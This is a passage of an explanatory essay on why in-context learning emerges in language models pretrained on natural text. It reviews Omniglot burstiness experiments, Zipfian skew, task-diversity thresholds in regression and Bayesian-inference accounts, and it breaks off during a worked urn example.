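# Why in-context learning emerges from pretraining on natural text, and what toy models leave unexplained

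## What in-context learning is and why its origin is a puzzle

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because of information in its prompt, the text a user supplies, without any change to the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into a prediction. For example, a user can type a few English words with their French equivalents, add one more English word, and get its French equivalent back. This doesn't retrain the model, so the next user starts from the same one.

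In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of text in web pages, books and Wikipedia. Researchers still disagree about why such training produces a model that picks up tasks from examples.

### One prompt, worked through

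One of the tests that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 was a small word puzzle. They took common English words, put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and scored the model on recovering the original. A prompt for the puzzle looks like this (the first line is theirs, the others follow the same recipe):

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
h.a/r!v e.s,t = harvest
m!o/r.n i,n!g = morning
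g/a.r!d e,n =
```

This is a few-shot prompt, which consists of several worked input-output examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new input. The model continues the text, and the answer counts as correct if the continuation is "garden". GPT-3 recovered 8.26% of the words with an instruction but no demonstrations (the zero-shot condition), 45.4% with one demonstration, and 67.2% with a hundred. The weights were the same in all three conditions, so the gain must come from the prompt.

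By contrast, on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with many. Most of the second score therefore comes from in-weights learning, which means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, regardless of the examples in the prompt.

Most prompts draw on both, and a correct answer does not show how much each contributed. One way to separate them is to use a prompt where they lead to different answers. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used film reviews with the labels swapped, so that "a great movie" is labelled "negative" and "terrible film" is labelled "positive". The model then has to label "a smile on your face". Associations from training favour "positive", while the demonstrations favour "negative".

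The word "learning" may overstate what happens here. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in training. On the word puzzles they leaned towards learning, because such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in web text, though they could not confirm that. Demonstrations also do not always help. On another of the puzzles, which involved restoring words spelled backwards, GPT-3's accuracy stayed below 0.5% with no examples, with one, and with a hundred.

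### What the model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. For GPT-3, a token averages about 0.7 of a word. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can process at once. GPT-3's window holds 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly ten to a hundred demonstrations of a typical task.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, has a single objective. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to

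$$\text{choose } w \text{ to maximise} \quad \sum_{\text{windows}} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_w(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

The outer sum runs over the windows of the training text, and the inner sum runs over the $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ in each window. $P_w$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to a token based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns as much probability as possible to the tokens that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token given one tenth has a loss of 2.3.

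A language model processes a few-shot prompt the same way as any other string. If $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the demonstration inputs and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ their outputs, the model computes the next-token distribution $P_w(\cdot \mid c_1 x_1 \cdots c_k x_k\, c_{\text{query}})$.

These models are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list in two steps. First, attention heads at each position score all earlier positions for relevance, gather information from them in proportion to the scores, and add the result to that position's list. Then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

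Attention is the only way one token can affect the prediction at another, so any account of in-context learning has to involve attention. A head's weights are fixed after training, but its attention scores depend on the prompt, so a frozen network can behave differently from one prompt to the next. Heads in later layers can also use what earlier heads have written. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, with 96 in each of its 96 layers. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a more recent family of open models from Swiss universities, in which the smaller version has 32 layers of 32 heads and the larger has 80 layers of 64.

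### Why the ability is surprising

About 60% of GPT-3's training mix was filtered web pages, another 22% was pages that people had linked to from elsewhere, and the rest was books and Wikipedia. Such text contains few lists of input-output pairs that end with an input whose output is missing. For Chen and colleagues, the puzzle is this mismatch between the training text and the prompts that the model later handles.

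The training objective does not explain in-context learning either, since it weights every token equally and has no term for tasks or examples. Earlier researchers who wanted networks to learn from a handful of examples designed the training for that goal. For instance, they reshuffled which label went with which item in every training sequence, so that memorising the pairings was useless. By contrast, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that neither the transformer architecture nor the objective used to train language models was explicitly designed for in-context learning.

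It is unsurprising that language models use context, because pretraining rewards anything that lowers the loss, and earlier text helps predict what comes next. Knowing that a document is a French recipe, for example, makes its next word easier to predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that using earlier elements to predict later ones is in some sense just what such a model is for. The narrower puzzle is why this ability extends to arbitrary mappings, in a format that rarely appears in the training text, when the model could have used its capacity to memorise more facts.

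The size of the effect in 2020 made that question pressing. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, scored 4% on a question-answering test called Natural Questions without any task-specific training. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many weights, scored 29.9% from a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that zero-shot performance improved steadily with size, while few-shot performance improved faster because larger models gained more from the same examples.

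### Two measures that go by one name

Studies measure in-context learning in different ways. Some use few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers on prompts like the one above. Olsson and colleagues instead compared the model's loss on the 500th token of a context of ordinary text with its loss on the 50th. The later token should be easier to predict if the model uses what it has read. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this drop in loss the token-loss difference and argue that the literature has confused it with few-shot accuracy.

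To see how the two can differ, suppose we test three checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training) on antonym prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:".

| Checkpoint | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference | Antonym prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Middle | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Late | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 60% |

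Between the early and middle checkpoints, the model learns to copy from earlier text. Five hundred tokens into a novel, the characters' names have already appeared, so copying helps much more there than at token 50. It doesn't help with the antonyms, because the answer "slow" is not in the prompt. Between the middle and late checkpoints, the model gets better at working out what a text is about from its first few words. This lowers the losses at tokens 50 and 500 equally, so the difference between them stays the same while few-shot accuracy rises sharply. Ten antonym pairs take up about forty tokens, so the whole prompt ends before token 50, the first position used to calculate the difference.

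Real models come close to this. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability. The difference hardly changed for the rest of training, and it was nearly the same in small models as in one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of the context. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, keeps rising with model size. The 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the full model got nearly all of them right.

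The token-loss difference is still useful because it needs no list of tasks chosen by the experimenter and covers everything in ordinary text. But explaining why it jumps does not yet explain why GPT-3 can remove the punctuation inserted into a word like "succession".

### What a good explanation has to deliver

Much of the evidence on the origin of in-context learning comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose generating rule the experimenter controls. Chan and colleagues built their training data from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by twenty people. Each training sequence showed a small transformer eight labelled characters, then a ninth character whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the task by memorising the labels.

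The setup allows a separate test for each kind of learning. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters the network had never seen and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so only the context could help the network do better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the queried character out of the context. Chance on this test was about 1 in 1,600. Web text doesn't allow such a clean separation. The setup also lets experimenters change one property of the data, retrain, and see which score changes. However, a sequence of labelled characters is very different from a web page, and a property that matters in one may matter little in the other.

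An explanation of in-context learning in real language models should establish at least when in training the ability appears, which data produce it, what mechanism inside the network carries it out, which tasks it covers, and whether it lasts. Timing can already rule out some accounts. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy begin to rise around training step 1,000 and continue rising through step 143,000, so an account of only the early rise leaves most of the curve unexplained. A correlation between the training data and the ability is weak evidence that the data produce it. A stronger test is to alter the training text and see whether the ability suffers.

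An explanation of in-context learning needs to identify a mechanism because a model can reach the right answer in more than one way. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that assign made-up endings to "big", "small", "one" and "many", show three of the four combinations on invented words, and ask for the fourth. In one prompt, the correct form for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", while copying from the most similar demonstration yields "wug-or-um". About a third of the 17 models tested preferred the copied form. An ordinary few-shot test would not have distinguished those models from the rest, because both strategies would have produced the same answers.

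In-context learning does not always persist once it appears. Some of Chan and colleagues' networks first relied on the context, then shifted towards memory as training went on. Wen and colleagues report that much larger models, trained on real text, switch back and forth between following the task and following a superficial pattern in the prompt.

### Why the evidence comes from open base models

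These questions are about training, so answering them requires more than a finished model. Outsiders have at most one checkpoint of GPT-3. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and 154 checkpoints for each. The models were all trained on public data in the same order, so researchers can look up exactly what data a model had been trained on by any given step. Apertus and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo offer similar openness for much longer training runs. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

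These are base models, so researchers can study them after pretraining alone. The strongest deployed models have also gone through later stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, to which the developers deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning. The model then goes through fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If a model can follow demonstrations after all this, the skill may come from web text or from the thousands of tasks that its developers added later. Similarly, Wen and colleagues left out every mid-training checkpoint because they wanted all their checkpoints to come from the same shuffled mix of data.

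Later training can also strengthen or weaken the ability itself. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened both the use of prior associations and the capacity to learn new input-label mappings, but strengthened the use of prior associations more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction tuning removed models' ability to follow swapped labels, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on free-text tasks that require close adaptation to the prompt. The tuned version had the higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and the lower loss in 2, although tuned models could still use demonstrations to bring out general capabilities.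 *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that reliance on prompt information that contradicts memorised facts first rises during instruction tuning and then falls.

Small open models sometimes lack the ability being studied. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced the order in which the parts of one such ability appear across checkpoints of OLMo 2. The same test gave no result on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, because that model performed at chance at all six checkpoints.

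### Four views of the origin

Four explanations dominate the debate. They don't strictly compete, since one may describe which features of the data encourage in-context learning and another how the network responds to them. The first is that items in natural text come in bursts, frequent in one document and absent from most others, and that this clustering, together with a long tail of rare items, makes learning from the context useful. The second is that once the training data contain enough different tasks, a general rule for inferring the task requires less of the model than memorising each one. The third attributes the ability to a circuit built around induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of whatever followed it. The fourth is that ordinary text contains task examples in the form of parallel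 structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template.

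## The view that clustered, skewed data makes learning from context worthwhile

A local news story about a councillor called Ingrid Halvorsen will probably name her several times. Her surname is rare, so a language model's weights store little information about it, and from those weights alone the model would predict a more common surname after "Ingrid". From the second mention on, the model can find the surname in the context. Chan and colleagues argue that the properties of language that produce such cases may explain why training on it leads to in-context learning.

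Burstiness is the clustering of an item, like this surname, in a few documents. Language also has many rare items, because word frequencies roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. A word's meaning can also change from one document to the next. "Bank" may mean a riverside in one document and a lender in another, though it usually keeps one sense within a document.

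A model sees a rare name too seldom to memorise it, but the few occurrences tend to come close together (burstiness), so an earlier one helps the model predict the next. When a word's meaning changes between documents, a stored association is sometimes wrong, and only the context shows which sense applies.

Chan and colleagues place language between ordinary supervised learning and older few-shot training. In ordinary supervised learning, every class appears regularly with a fixed label that a network can gradually memorise, while the older few-shot training reshuffled the labels in every sequence. Language mixes common words, whose fairly stable meanings are worth memorising, with words that are rare or shift in meaning, for which it helps to use the context.

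### A sequence that two strategies can solve

To test the argument, Chan and colleagues varied which Omniglot characters appeared together in a training sequence. In a bursty sequence, the character in the query (the ninth and last, whose label the network must predict) also appears three times among the eight labelled ones. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label. With invented names for the characters, a bursty sequence looks like this:

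```
ka 412   ro 87   ka 412   mi 1190   ro 87   ka 412   ro 87   zu 5   ka ?
```

The network can reach the answer, 412, in two ways. It can compare the last character with the earlier ones, find the three that match, and copy their label. Or it can ignore the context and recall from its weights that "ka" goes with 412, which has been its label throughout training. Training rewards both equally, so which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

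In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters come at random from the full set. With 1,600 characters, the query has about a one in 200 chance of appearing among the eight in the context, so only recall works reliably.

After training, the two tests measure the two strategies separately. The in-context test gives four examples each of two new characters, so recall doesn't help, while the in-weights test can't be solved by copying.

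A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. But burstiness with only a few characters was not enough for strong in-context learning. When Chan and colleagues held the share at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning improved again and memory declined. The decline was partly because each character was now rarer, but even after the same number of exposures per character, the network with 1,600 characters had memorised far less. Rotating and mirroring the images to give 12,800 characters further improved in-context learning and further reduced memory.

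To imitate shifting meanings, they gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random to use throughout each sequence. This also strengthened in-context learning. So did increasing the variation within each class, from one fixed image per character, to images with added noise, to drawings by twenty different people. The effect of variation surprised them because varied handwriting makes it harder both to match the query to the context and to memorise, though it evidently hurt memorising more.

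### Why one kind of learning crowds out the other

Training changes the weights only to the extent that the predictions are wrong. Once a network confidently recalls that "ka" goes with 412, its loss on the sequence above is close to zero, so training does very little to teach it matching. Likewise, once a network predicts the answer confidently by matching, training does very little to teach it to recall the pair.

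Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, turned part of this into a theorem. Their tasks consist of short blocks of tokens, such as "ab, gh, ab, g", where the correct continuation is "h". They built the properties of language into these tasks as three quantities:

- $f_r$ is the share of tokens that are rare, which here means that the network never meets the same one twice.
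- $f_v$ is the frequency with which a common token's usual partner gives way to a different one.
- $b$ is the average number of times a pair appears in the context.

For a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, they proved that once the network has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) for the in-context circuit shrinks to about

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

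of its former size. This is the share of queries on which memory fails. If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens change partner 5% of the time, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the in-context circuit learns from about a seventh of the signal it would otherwise get. With half the tokens rare, the factor is 0.525.

They also proved that the gradient grows in proportion to $b$, as long as the context contains many more blocks than $b$. This is because each repetition of the relevant pair adds the same evidence, while the irrelevant pairs add none on average. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that burstiness may also help by bringing related items closer together. Reddy had earlier found that the data had similar effects in a much smaller model.

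These theorems make the argument precise, but they depend on strong assumptions. For example, rare tokens get a new random representation each time, so they cannot be memorised. In Musat and colleagues' model, memory forms first and delays in-context learning, whereas in the Omniglot experiments some of Chan and colleagues' networks relied on the context first and later shifted towards memory. One likely reason for the difference is that 1,600 handwritten characters take much longer to memorise than a fixed table of token pairs.

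### How a Zipfian distribution lets both survive

Large language models recall facts and also learn from prompts, so a strict trade-off can't be right for them. In the experiments so far, every character was equally common overall. Chan and colleagues next drew 12,800 characters from distributions of the form

$$p(\text{character of rank } r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where a larger exponent $\alpha$ means more skew. At $\alpha = 0$ all characters are equally likely, and the network learned from context but memorised nothing. At $\alpha = 1$ the ten most common characters make up about 29% of draws, while one halfway down the ranking turns up about once in 64,000. The network memorised those ten and still learned from context. At $\alpha = 3$ the top three characters account for 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared.

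Natural languages have an exponent of about 1, strikingly close to the best exponent Chan and colleagues found. They call the match a coincidence and note that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

The coexistence is also weaker than it sounds. The networks memorized only the ten most common characters, and accuracy on the rest stayed at chance for every exponent. The in-context test compares only the labels 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether a network would use the context when any label is allowed. In that case, the network trained at $\alpha = 1$ often picked a label that wasn't in the context, and did so more than other networks.

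Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, repeated the experiment and found that both abilities survived only under narrow conditions, and neither was at its best. The network's design can also matter as much as the data. Widening the output of the image encoder, which processes each character before it reaches the transformer, from 64 to 512 numbers nearly eliminated in-context learning. A transformer with 12 layers learned from context better than one with four. The researchers suspect that when a single image representation contains enough information to identify the character, the network stops using the context.

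### Whether the data need a transformer

Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same sequences. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier item directly. They tried two kinds, each with 2 and with 12 layers, and 15 training settings for each. None ever beat chance on the in-context test. They concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

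The claim about data has held up better than the claim about architecture. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, ran a similar test on 13 architectures in 1,512 training runs. No architecture learned from context when none of the sequences were bursty. When at least 90% were bursty, all three kinds of recurrent network learned from context in their best runs, though they failed on average. Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky settings. Attention seems to make in-context learning much easier to acquire on these data, without being strictly required.

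The transformers also differed from one another. One modelled on Llama 2 strongly favoured the context when half the sequences were bursty, while one modelled on GPT-2 did so only when 90% were. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because the two designs encode position differently.

### What happens beyond handwritten characters

Burstiness is not always enough to produce in-context learning. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of bursty sequences with photographs of objects, pictures of textures, and EEG recordings of brain activity. Burstiness alone produced no in-context learning on any of them.

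For the images, exact copies made the difference. The networks learned to use the context when Bratulić and colleagues filled it with three copies of the query picture instead of three different pictures from its class. The networks could then also use the context with new classes and with pictures that were not copies. On Omniglot, a single exact copy was enough, so Bratulić and colleagues concluded that burstiness is not essential.

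Their explanation is that the network has to learn two operations, each useless without the other. It must attach each label to the image before it and find the images that resemble the query. Judging resemblance between photographs is hard, so the network doesn't start learning either operation. When the context contains an exact copy of the query, the comparison is trivial, so the network learns to attach labels and can then get better at judging resemblance.

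This seems to contradict the finding that varied handwriting helps. The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on how hard matching is relative to memorising. When each character is one fixed image, both are easy and the network memorises. Varied drawings make memorising harder, but the network can still match them because the characters are simple. With photographs, matching is too hard for the network to start learning it. Exact copies make matching easy, while memorising still requires the network to learn a varied class.

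Bratulić and colleagues tested the other half of this comparison by making memorising harder. Networks trained on 200, 400 or 600 characters had shown no in-context learning. When the researchers swapped the query's label for another in 20% of sequences, keeping the swap consistent within each bursty sequence, the networks learned from context. In Musat and colleagues' formula, the swaps correspond to raising $f_v$ from 0 to 0.2, which raises the factor by the same amount when there are no rare tokens.

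In-context learning on EEG data needed both swapped labels and exact copies. On three new datasets, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, burstiness alone gave 33 to 34%. Adding swapped labels raised accuracy to 35 to 39%, and adding exact copies as well raised it to 38 to 48%. These gains are modest, and Bratulić and colleagues report that results vary a lot between runs when the in-weights task is simple.

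For language, though, the correction barely weakens the theory, because a repeated word usually produces the same tokens, so bursty text already contains many exact copies. Bratulić and colleagues counted repeated strings in Wikipedia and two collections of web text. Even in the least repetitive of the three, a 2,048-token window contained on average more than five repetitions of ten-token strings.

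### The step from clustered words to tasks

A more serious problem is that the training data has the format of a few-shot prompt. Chan and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning without training designed for it, and they did keep the labels fixed. But every training sequence is still a list of labelled examples that ends in a query, and only the query's label counts towards the loss.

Ordinary text contains few such lists and doesn't mark which parts are inputs and which are outputs. The Omniglot experiments show that burstiness can lead a network to favour one of two strategies when the data already consist of demonstrations, but not how a model trained on text with recurring words learns to use demonstrations.

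In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) argue that the in-context learning produced by training on input-output examples is a different phenomenon from the kind that emerges in language models. They cite a model that learned to infer linear and cosine functions from examples but failed on compositions of the two, whereas language models handle a broad range of tasks. The Omniglot networks fall between these two cases because their training data have the format of few-shot tasks but do not force them to use the context.

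The test is also narrow. The characters are new, but the task is always to find a match and copy its label. This covers extractive tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt, such as recalling the councillor's surname, but not abstractive tasks, where the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. For example, when GPT-3 turns "g/a.r!d e,n" into "garden", no earlier example contains the word. Musat and colleagues' tasks are broader and include chains of several look-ups, but their main examples still end by retrieving a token from the prompt.

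In-context learning may also require contrast within a context, not just repetition. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends burstiness to degrees of similarity in real language tasks, and finds that contrast within a context determines whether a model learns from it or copies labels indiscriminately. Burstiness alone doesn't guarantee this contrast, though Chan and colleagues' sequences include some because a second character also appears three times.

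### What the view predicts for real text

Despite this gap, the view makes predictions that researchers can test on language models:

- Training windows in which items recur more often should produce better few-shot learning, and breaking up related passages should weaken it.
- Text with more rare words should contribute more to the ability than text with few.
- Because language is Zipfian, recall of common facts and learning from context should develop together.
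- Other naturally clustered and skewed sequences should produce in-context learning too.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the closest tests of the first prediction in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on the same 150 billion tokens of text and changed only how documents shared a window. They measured burstiness by the Zipf coefficient within each window, the exponent $\alpha$ fitted to its token frequencies, and treated a lower value as more bursty. The table gives their results for windows of 2,048 tokens.

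| Contents of each window | Zipf coefficient | Few-shot accuracy | Trivia answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2.122 | 63.5% | 10.3% |
| Documents from one source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% | 11.3% |
| Attention limited to one document | 2.119 | 70.5% | 11.6% |

The first three rows fit the prediction. Few-shot accuracy and memory both rise with burstiness, which fits the idea that the two develop together in skewed data. The last row is harder to explain, because the model that could attend only to the current document scored more than five points higher on few-shot accuracy than the one-source model, although both had the same burstiness coefficient. Zhao and colleagues conclude that bursty windows may help mainly because they contain fewer distracting documents. The comparison is imperfect, since the coefficient appears to describe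 the whole window and the last model used only part of it at a time. Still, it suggests that relevant context matters more than repetition.

The best evidence about rare words comes from Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*. They searched 2.5 million windows of the training text of OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, for those that would change the weights in the same direction as training on few-shot prompts. They then trained the model a little further on fewer than 2,000 of these windows. In the most favourable case, few-shot accuracy at detecting spam rose from 45% to 65%, compared with 47% after training on random windows. Accuracy without examples in the prompt barely changed, so the gain was specific to learning from examples.

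The selected windows were no closer in subject to the test tasks than random text, but they contained more rare words, as the view predicts. However, extending the context from 128 tokens to as many as 1,024 improved predictions less in these windows than in random ones, the opposite of what one would expect if in-context learning came simply from text where context is useful. Han and colleagues suggest that such windows are hard because they mix relevant and irrelevant context, and that a model learns by having to sort one from the other. They describe their analysis as mainly correlational.

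Han and colleagues also used the Zipf coefficient and found lower values in the helpful windows, but they read a lower value as less bursty, while Zhao and colleagues read it as more bursty. The coefficient measures how steeply word frequency falls with rank inside one window. Burstiness also requires that those words be absent from other documents, which the coefficient doesn't measure, so neither study settles whether burstiness itself helps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) proposes a more direct measure for text, based on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat.

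The prediction about other kinds of data has been fairly accurate. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA, on rules for transforming strings of eight bits, written in the DNA alphabet. Its accuracy rose steadily as they added examples. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, then compared correct examples with ones whose outputs they had shuffled. Correct examples helped models of language, DNA, proteins, images, number sequences and time series. This is evidence against explanations that depend on something peculiar to human language, but it is compatible with explanations based on burstiness and skew, which many natural sequences share. Correct examples did not help chess models, and they helped music models only a little, after many examples. The view can explain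 those failures only if chess and music lack the clustering or the long tail that the other data have.

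## The view that many tasks make a general rule cheaper than memorising

The Omniglot networks had only one task, whereas ordinary text involves a great many, and the second view attributes in-context learning to their number. A network that meets only a few tasks in training can store each one and use the prompt to work out which applies. Each extra task takes more capacity to store, but a general procedure for inferring a task from examples takes the same capacity however many tasks there are. Past some number of tasks, learning the general procedure should therefore take less capacity than memorising them all.

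### Text as the product of hidden topics

The idea grew out of a proposal that has no general procedure in it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every document has a hidden topic, or "concept", which governs how one word follows another. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word of such a page, a model has to infer from the earlier sentences what kind of page it is. The same inference would help with this prompt:

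```
Frédéric Chopin was Polish
Giuseppe Verdi was Italian
Edvard Grieg was
```

In effect, the model averages over the concepts $\theta$ it knows, weighting each by how probable the prompt makes it:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The prompt is a strange document, because no biography jumps from "Polish" to "Giuseppe Verdi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if the evidence within each example outweighs the distortion caused by the jumps between examples. Suppose each example is typically ten times as likely under the biography concept as under a rival, and each jump favours the rival by at most a factor of four. Each example then multiplies the odds on "biography" by at least 2.5, so five examples raise even odds to about 98 to 1. Longer examples help, because the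 words of the input also carry evidence.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, that the separator between examples is not strong evidence for any one concept, and that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training text.

Xie and colleagues tested the account by generating 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. Unlike the Omniglot sequences, these documents were not formatted as few-shot prompts, so the experiment is closer to the original puzzle. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer answered 60% of prompts correctly and a 16-layer one answered 85%. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, reached 96%, perhaps because it resembles the process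 that generated the text.

Models trained on a single concept showed no in-context learning, and neither did models trained on text that contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. So variety alone isn't enough, and documents also need a consistent hidden topic for the model to infer.

The model also failed on prompts from five new concepts, so it could only select among concepts it already knew. This is a serious limit if GPT-3 really learned its word puzzles from the prompt. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining familiar operations such as copying and reordering, but they did not test this.

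### A pool of regression problems

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) went far beyond five concepts and studied what happens when the number of training tasks grows into the thousands. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. An example consisted of an input $x$, also eight numbers, and an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from the examples before it.

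Before training, they drew a pool of $D$ tasks from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Every training sequence used a task from the pool, with fresh inputs and noise. They then tested the network on new tasks from the same distribution.

Regression suits this question because the best possible predictor is known exactly in both cases. If the task must come from the pool, the best estimate of $w$ is an average of the pool's members, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

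$$\hat w_{\text{pool}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the task could be any draw from the Gaussian, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

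Here $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and outputs seen so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the pool. The pool estimate has a lower training loss because every training task comes from the pool.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the pool estimate, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved closer to ridge regression, though this alone could mean that it hadn't finished memorising. So Raventós and colleagues kept the pool fixed and trained on more sequences per task. In smaller pools the extra training produced more memorising, as one would expect. But past a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it brought the network closer to ridge regression, and the network solved unseen tasks about as well as ridge does.

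At that pool size, the pool estimate still did clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, so the pool had not become dense enough to cover every possible task. Raventós and colleagues also built a blurred version of the pool estimate, with the amount of blur tuned for new tasks. The transformer beat that as well, so it had not just memorised the pool imprecisely.

The threshold depends on the network, the training and the tasks. For a smaller network it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. For tasks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden numbers, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$, which is modest growth given that the space of possible tasks expands exponentially with the number of hidden numbers.

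### The two predictors, with two urns

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) turned this pair of estimates into a general scheme in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The scheme has two predictors, each ideal under its own assumption about the current task. The memorising predictor assumes the task is one of those seen in training, while the generalising predictor assumes it may be any draw from the wider distribution that the training tasks came from.

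Their simplest setting uses urns of coloured balls. Suppose the training sequences came equally often from two urns, one with 90% red balls and 10% blue, the other with 10% red and 90% blue. Each ball goes back into its urn after it is drawn. A new sequence begins red, red, blue.

The memorising predictor computes how likely each of the two urns is to be the source of the draws. The 90% urn gives these draws with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the 10% urn with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The odds are nine to one for the 90% urn, so the probability that the next ball is red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

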